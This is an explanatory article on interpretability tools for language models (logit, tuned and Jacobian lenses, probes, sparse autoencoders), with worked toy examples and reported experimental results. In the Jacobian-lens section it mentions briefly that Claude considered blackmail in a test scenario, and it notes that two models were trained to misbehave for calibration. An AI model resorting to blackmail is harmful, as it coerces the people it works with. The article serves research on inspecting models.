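# Limits of post-hoc interpretability tools for language models: lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders

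## How language models are explained after training

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained machine-learning model, using tools that played no part in its training. Language models need such tools because their developers design the training process but not the model that results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms their models have learned. Three widely used families of tools (lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders) assign meanings to the numbers a trained model computes as it produces its output.

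One prompt makes a convenient example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the company Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model may do the same, or it may have picked up a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. Both routes end in the same word, so this answer alone cannot tell them apart. (The same researchers found evidence of the two-step route, with a shortcut running alongside it.)

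### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so information from "Dallas" can reach "is", where the model predicts the next word. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes the information at each position separately.

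The usual picture of how the layers fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

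The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream itself does no computation, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, "Austin" has the highest probability.

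The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. In a large model it can be tens of thousands of numbers long, and there is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to mean anything. If someone rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically. So to look for "Texas" in the activation at "is", a researcher needs some idea of how the model would represent it.

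### Concepts as directions

Most of the tools assume that a concept is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers at once. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the image of sliders: for each input the model sets thousands of them, one per direction. The best-known early evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

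There is also a reason to expect models to store concepts as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a typical network layer begins with a linear function, so a neuron can pick out a concept stored as a direction in one step, while concepts stored in other ways would take several steps to read.

It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. The strong version is that every concept is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute. Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. The survey describes an attempt to decode the board from the activations of a model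 trained on Othello moves. Linear readouts were 62–75% accurate when stones were labelled black or white, and 99% accurate when they were labelled "my stone" or "your stone". The survey counts 447 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from 2 in 2022, and finds that a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed how this can happen in a tiny network that had to store five features, or properties of the input, in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in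 directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

Storing more features than dimensions makes the features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. If features are rare, two are seldom active at once, and the network can filter out most of the noise. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) showed that the number still grows exponentially even if a later layer must be able to read each feature linearly.

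None of this proves that large language models work this way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often find such neurons, but they can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, or as a property of the input that people can understand. They leaned towards a third definition, a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to, but admitted that this is slightly circular.

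### What each tool would look for

A lens turns a middle-layer activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The simplest kind applies the model's own unembedding directly to the activation, skipping the remaining layers. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher would check whether "Texas" ranks near the top at some middle layer before "Austin" replaces it.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a model's activations. For example, they could collect prompts about many cities, label each with its state, train the probe, and check whether it predicts Texas for Dallas.

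A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. It needs no labels beforehand. The researcher would look for a unit that is active on the Dallas prompt and that, in other texts, switches on where Texas is the subject. The usual name for such a unit is a latent, which leaves open whether the model itself uses it. (Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE called a transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute.)

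### Interventions and faithfulness

Finding "Texas" with one of these tools shows that something in the activation goes with Texas. To learn whether the model relies on it, researchers change the activation and watch the output. There are three common ways to do so, given here for a direction $d$ of length 1:

- Steering adds some amount of the direction: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$.
- Ablation removes whatever lies along it: $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d$.
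- Patching swaps one component for another, for instance the Texas component for the California component from a prompt about Oakland, and leaves the rest alone.

If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, ablating the right direction should make "Austin" less likely, and patching in California should produce "Sacramento". An explanation is faithful when it correctly predicts the results of such interventions. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this precise by requiring the predicted change in a token's score to be within a stated tolerance of the observed change. For example, if an explanation attributes 3 points of the score for "Austin" to the Texas direction, removing that direction should lower the score by about 3 points. Faithfulness in this sense depends on which interventions are tested and how much error is allowed.

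Intervention tests can push a model's activations into states that never occurred in training, and the model's response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. Guide Labs therefore considers such a test valid only if training has prepared the model for the altered states. Some tests are also partly circular. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method holds early layers at the edited values, which guarantees that certain internal effects match the prediction. They give most weight to changes in the model's output.

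### Why a good score can mislead

Each tool has its own training objective or test, none of which measures faithfulness. The tuned lens, a later design from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), learns a separate map for each layer and is trained to match the model's final output. If the activation at some layer holds both "Texas" and faint signs of "Austin", the lens scores better by showing "Austin", the final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a rival lens, reports this tendency to "skip ahead" on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps.

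Researchers judge a probe by its accuracy on labelled examples. The activation at "Dallas" may well carry information about Texas, because the two words often occur together, and a probe will find that information even if the model goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin" without using it. Researchers judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds activations and how few latents it needs. An SAE made ever larger and sparser would eventually have one latent for each data point, as Sharkey and colleagues describe, and would then score very well on both measures while explaining nothing.

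An experiment in the *Global Workspace* paper shows that a lens can find a representation even when the model is not using it for the task. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, and their lens found the language's name at similar rates whatever the task. They then patched the name, for example from Spanish to French. The model answered as if the passage were French when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It evidently had information about the language in both cases, but did not rely on the representation the lens had found when continuing the text. The experiment used only eight passages, though the pattern was close to uniform across them.

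### The three alleged costs

Critics of post-hoc tools raise three objections. First, a tool can be wrong about the model, reporting a step the model never took or missing one it did. Second, the results depend on contested choices, such as which layer to read, how many latents to allow, what text to train the tool on, or which random seed to start from. Third, someone must rebuild the tool for each new model because the activations are different, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the SAE for a single layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself.

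Guide Labs offers a general argument behind these charges. The company has an interest in the conclusion, since it develops an alternative, a model called Steerling-8B with explanations built into its training. The argument starts from what ordinary training optimises. For a text of $N$ tokens the standard loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next. Nothing in it depends on whether the activations split into units a person could name. Of two models with equal loss, one might have a clean Texas direction and the other nothing of the kind, and training would have no preference between them. Probes and SAEs, however, are informative about the model's reasoning only if such structure exists. Guide Labs concludes that their failures follow from the way the model was made, so that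 a better probe or a better SAE would not remove them. It adds that models with the same accuracy can differ arbitrarily in their internal mechanisms, which means that even a faithful account of one training run may not hold for the next.

This shows that ordinary training does not guarantee interpretable structure, but not that the structure is missing, and Guide Labs grants that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle. Its stronger claim, that a model's representations "have no reason to be interpretable", seems overstated. If later layers can use concepts more easily when they are stored as directions, then training a model to predict well is a reason for those directions to form. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that the standard loss promotes linear structure, but these cover only the last layer, and most of the interesting readings come from the middle layers. The model may also use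 directions for which people have no word. Differences between training runs affect how far an explanation generalises, but they are no objection to an explanation of the one model that a company has deployed.

Doubts about training a model first and explaining it later extend beyond firms with an alternative to promote. Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that the strategy "may not be optimal". They also observe that, as of early 2025, many attempts to train models to have interpretable activations had reduced performance too much.

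Defenders of post-hoc tools argue that science often relies on external instruments. Cells were not designed to be viewed under a microscope, but biologists learned to trust it by checking what it showed against other evidence. Lindsey and colleagues make the same comparison, and report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat the tool's output as a hypothesis, fix their labels for the latents in advance, and then intervene on the original model. Researchers can also calibrate a tool on a model they have deliberately given known peculiarities, as *Global Workspace* did with two models trained to misbehave. Barez and colleagues regard the present limits as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

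Calibration is a good answer to the objection that these tools make errors, and it can settle some of the disputes over choices, but it helps less with upkeep. Lee and colleagues stress that evidence from one language model may not carry over to another with different training data or a different design. They add that language models go out of date, whereas the universe does not change overnight while physicists gather evidence about it. Researchers who rely on calibration may therefore have to repeat it for each new model.

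## Lenses: reading a middle layer as words

The main lenses all end with the model's own unembedding. They differ in what they put in place of the layers they skip.

The oldest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. ("Logits" is another name for the scores.) It simply leaves out the updates that the later layers would have added:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

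Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The lens requires no training. When nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the readings moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer.

Leaving out the updates can cause two problems. If the later layers add much the same vector to every activation, the unembedding receives an input that lacks it. Different layers may also store the same information along different directions. Nora Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for both, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer they learn a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and apply them before the logit lens:

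$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

They keep the language model fixed and train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the lens's probabilities $q$ match the model's final probabilities $p$. The quantity they minimise is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every token $v$.

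The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, has no training target. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Imagine nudging the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly. The final activation at the same position, and at every later position $t'$, will shift in response. For a small enough nudge the shift is linear, and the matrix that describes it is the Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

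$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from how the model uses it in one particular context. Because later positions count too, a word can rank high even if the model is unlikely to say it next.

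### A toy example

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions and its vocabulary has three tokens. The rows of the unembedding are (1, 0) for "Texas", (0, 1) for "Austin" and (0, −1) for "piano". Rescaling and softmax do not matter here.

On the Dallas prompt, a middle layer holds a strong Texas signal and a faint Austin one, which would be (1, 0.2) in the final layer's coordinates. But the middle layer stores everything rotated 90 degrees clockwise, so the actual activation is (0.2, −1). The logit lens multiplies this activation by the unembedding and gets 0.2 for "Texas", −1 for "Austin" and 1 for "piano", so its top word is "piano".

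If the later layers only turned the activation back, the model would output "Texas". A map trained to match that output would learn the same quarter turn and correctly read "Texas" at the middle layer.

Now suppose a later layer has a switch that adds 3 to the Austin coordinate whenever the Texas signal exceeds 0.5. The final activation becomes (1, 3.2), and the model outputs "Austin". If the Texas signal is always either 0 or 1 in the training texts, a linear map can imitate the switch with zero error by adding three times the Texas signal to the Austin coordinate. Training will therefore find this map, and the lens will output "Austin" at a layer that mostly represents Texas.

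The Jacobian comes out differently. When the Texas signal is 0 or 1, a tiny nudge does not carry it across the threshold, so the switch contributes nothing to the derivative. Only the quarter turn remains. The two matrices are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the lenses give these scores:

| Lens | Vector it passes to the unembedding | Texas | Austin | piano |
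|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0.2, −1) | 0.2 | −1 | **1** |
| Tuned lens | (1, 3.2) | 1 | **3.2** | −3.2 |
| Jacobian lens | (1, 0.2) | **1** | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Real layers are messier than this, but both effects occur. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, describes a transformer whose middle layers sit in a rotated frame that the logit lens cannot read. A tuned lens rotated them back and made the computation visible several layers earlier. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the advantage of Jacobians much as the switch example does, in a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). In his account, a fitted map captures whatever the later layers tend to compute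 once a concept is present, while an infinitesimal nudge is too small to set off that further computation.

### Measured failures of the logit and tuned lenses

The logit lens worked less well on several later models than on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues could get no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

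They also found that the logit lens is systematically biased towards some tokens. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability over a large body of text as the model's final layer does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two average distributions was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the average outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family was 0.0068 bits. A word that ranks high in the logit lens may therefore do so whatever the text.

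The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted the final output much better, but it tends to skip ahead to that output. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to get from a description of Mars to the colour red. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens produced only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the model's layers, and gave "Mars" and "red" later. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards.

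The J-lens recovered the intermediate word most reliably on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing on poetry or on passages that evoke an unnamed concept. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's learned matrix was effectively the identity. Its better predictions there came from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, so the improvement did not depend on the activation.

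On next-token prediction the order reversed, with the tuned lens best and the J-lens worst. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a desirable property of their lens. Although they designed both the J-lens and the comparison, finding hidden intermediate steps does seem to be the right test for most uses of a lens.

They also tested whether the model relies on what each lens finds. On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Barez and colleagues go further and call the older lenses largely useless for interventions. This seems too strong for the logit lens, since earlier researchers had used it to decode directions and redirected a model's answers by patching along them.

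### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

The J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens. When Claude is considering blackmail in one test scenario, the lens outputs the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. For photosynthesis, the closest output is "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, from the average activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. It can output "blackmail" directly, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of an intermediate step.

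The concepts the J-lens can show depend partly on how the model's developer divided text into tokens. Nanda and two collaborators applied it to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often gave tokens meaning "what does this mean". Steering against the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, though ablating them had little effect. The researchers suspect that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations that the lens cannot show. They describe the finding as preliminary.

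The ranked list also does not show how the model relates the words in it, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". At some positions the top words make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise.

To identify which concepts are present in an activation, and not just how they rank, a researcher also has to choose how many J-lens vectors to use. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a sum of these vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only $k$ vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and call this number "somewhat arbitrary". These vectors never account for more than 10% of the activation's variance. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this part matters far more than its size suggests, because it serves as a shared workspace for the model's reasoning.

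Two theoretical papers help explain what the Jacobian lens picks out. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it favours "coherent features", which are roughly directions along which a small disturbance grows consistently through the later layers, so that averaging does not cancel it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens's reading as a prediction of a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text. On either account, the lens could easily miss a representation that matters in one rare context or whose effect varies from context to context.

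### Replications on open models

Nanda found the case for the J-lens over the logit lens persuasive, and his group reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens recovered English intermediate words from prompts in other languages and the intended word from misspelled prompts. The group's attempts to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results failed. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or the weaker model could explain this.

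On two-step factual questions, using the J-lens to replace the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answer, but replacing the answer's own direction worked better throughout. The directions for, say, "France" and "Paris" may overlap. If they do, swapping "France" for another country would also partly swap "Paris" for another capital, so the answer could change even if the model had not used France as a step. On Claude, swapping the intermediate worked significantly better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, which counts against this explanation for Claude. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy for the test to distinguish between the two possibilities.

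Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and give many false positives, though he thinks basically no existing interpretability technique would reliably flag everything important. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses more than to confirm them. He also notes that most of the J-lens's numerical advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions, since versions that ignore them do only slightly better than the logit lens.

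The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a more negative result. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. It ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the earliest layer and reached single digits only at the last one. Refitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made essentially no difference. Part of this is unsurprising, since the J-lens is also poor at predicting Claude's output, but the post reports that it did worse even on a task where it should in theory do better. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and may have little of the structure that the lens picks up in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and left open how their findings change with size.

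### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. The lens could fail in early layers because its average derivative summarises everything between the chosen layer and the last one, and errors can build up over that distance.

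The R-lens is an attempt to reduce those errors. Its developers describe it in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. They compute the Jacobian as before, but change how derivatives pass backwards through three kinds of operation:

- In normalisation, they treat the number the model divides by as a constant.
- In the activation function (the nonlinear step inside an MLP), they treat the nonlinear factor as a constant too.
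- Where the MLP multiplies two quantities together, they split the credit evenly between them instead of counting it twice.

The language model still runs as before. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

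So at least some of the early noise came from the lens. Readings from these early layers still need care, because "Japan" could be an association with "sushi" that the model never uses. The developers tested this on 30 two-step questions by ablating the direction for the intermediate word in the first half of the layers. Ablating R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than ablating J-lens or logit-lens directions, except on two of the smaller models. The R-lens needs such checks because it no longer uses the model's true derivatives, so the definition of the J-lens doesn't justify its readings.

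Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the text produce very noisy derivatives, which spoil a simple average. The J++ method therefore sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They present this as early work, on a par with remarks at a lab meeting.

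### Directions that steer but cannot be read

Better derivatives may not help if a direction doesn't correspond to any word. Function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital, may be such directions. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built them by subtracting a model's average activation on prompts without worked examples from its average on prompts with them. Adding the difference to the activation on a new prompt often made the model perform the task with no examples.

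Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six open models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked but the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer, with 10% accuracy as the threshold for both. In three, the lens found the answer but steering failed. In the most striking case of the first kind, adding the steering vector at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the capital was among the logit lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time.

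This comparison is weak, partly because the lens readings came from runs without the vector, when the model may not have been computing the capital at all. Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, where it still showed almost nothing on the Llama and Gemma models. But at the last layer the logit lens is the model's own output, so it should show any answer that comes next. The steering test accepted an answer anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens test checked only one position, and this difference in scoring may explain some of the gap.

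In a check on a slightly larger set of cases, a simplified tuned lens left 13 of 14 such gaps in place. However, this lens could only stretch and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not have undone a rotation like the one in the toy example. A small nonlinear classifier recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 original cases, which suggests the information was sometimes there in a form the lenses could not decode.

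The function vectors themselves provide better evidence. Even when they steered with more than 90% accuracy, passing them through the unembedding gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf concludes that they encode an operation, such as "give the capital", rather than an answer. This is plausible, and it means that someone using the logit lens could miss a direction that changes the model's behaviour. Nadaf did not test the J-lens, but its averaging might hide such vectors too, because the word that "give the capital" makes more likely depends on the country in the prompt.

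### What each lens costs

The logit lens doesn't have to be rebuilt for each new model because it uses the model's own unembedding. Users have few choices to make beyond which layers to read, but the lens's main drawback is that its readings can be inaccurate.

The tuned lens needs training for each new model, though not always for a new version of an old one. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA. On general text, the lens's divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly. The tuned lens's tendency to skip steps is harder to fix, because it comes from the choice of training target, and more data would not remove it.

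The J-lens must be computed separately for each model, with one backward pass per dimension of the activation for every prompt. In practice this takes fairly little compute. On Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat both older lenses. Nanda's group fitted a rough version for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs, using four prompts.

Its readings also changed little when Gurnee and colleagues varied some of the choices that critics worry about: which positions to count, how to average and what text to use. Choosing the number $k$ and the range of layers to trust still requires judgement. The J++ lens should make fewer errors, but it adds decisions about how to cluster the activations, how to weight the clusters and which tokens to filter out. Filtering could remove a word that is usually spurious but is the correct reading on the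 prompt an investigator cares about.

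## Probes: information that is present and information that is used

A lens can only report words from the model's vocabulary. A probe can look for any property that researchers can label, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a statement is a lie. (The linear readouts of the Othello board described earlier were probes.)

The most common kind is logistic regression. For a yes-or-no property $z$ and an activation $h$, it computes

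$$p(z=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ is a number that shifts the threshold. To train the probe, researchers choose a layer and a token position, run the model on labelled texts and record the activations. They leave the model itself unchanged and adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

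where $p_i$ is the probe's probability for text $i$ and the last term discourages large weights. They then measure the probe's accuracy on texts it has not seen. A simpler method sets $w$ to the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

This procedure doesn't use the model's output. *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method (Belinkov, 2021), calls this disconnect a main limitation.

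### A toy example

Suppose a model judges whether customer reviews are positive or negative, and its activations have two dimensions. The first coordinate holds the tense of the review (above zero for past, below zero for present) and the second holds the sentiment. The model's output is simply the second coordinate. Researchers train a tense probe on four reviews:

| Review | Tense coordinate | Sentiment coordinate (the output) | Score from $w=(1,0)$ | Score from $w=(1,1)$ |
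|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Past, negative | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Present, negative | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Present, positive | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |

A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ correctly classifies the tense of every review. The model does not use this information, since setting the first coordinate to zero does not change any of the four outputs.

Training would probably not produce that probe. When a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression without the penalty on large weights tends towards the line with the widest margin. The nearest review is 1 away from the line with $w = (1, 0)$ and 1.41 away with $w = (1, 1)$, so the trained probe gives sentiment and tense equal weight. It still classifies all four reviews correctly, but it gives a past-tense review at $(1, -2)$ a score of −1 and labels it present tense.

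Tense and sentiment are uncorrelated across the four reviews. They correlate only in the two reviews with the weakest tense signal. Those two are the hardest to separate, so the correlation there is enough to tilt the probe's direction.

### How researchers established the gap, 2019–2022

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison they designed a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

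$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. With enough capacity and training data, a probe can learn to compute any property of the input from an activation that still identifies that input, and its success then reveals little about the model. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

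Other researchers disputed both the control and the preference for simple probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural task, because "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, so the ideal solver only memorises. According to Belinkov, the paper favours the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, a measure that penalises complex probes.

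Much of this dispute is about what a probe is for. A complex probe is suitable for testing whether information is still present at a layer in any form. A linear probe is better for testing whether the next layer could extract that information in one step, but neither probe can establish that the next layer does extract it.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether a probe can recover a property that a model did not need for its task. The models were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

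Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but remained about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. They also trained a model to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

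These were small models with one narrow task each. A modern language model trains on such varied text that almost any property helps with some of it, so a property can only be called unused for a particular output. This was the case in the experiment where Claude held the name of a passage's language but did not rely on it to continue the passage.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They studied BERT, an early transformer whose activations have 768 dimensions. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the reduced activations. As a control, they removed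 the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
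| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could locate the start and end of phrases well, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, far more than removing random directions. Probe accuracy did not predict the damage, although six properties are too few to say much about a correlation. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions ruins the model. The experiment also covers only BERT's last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

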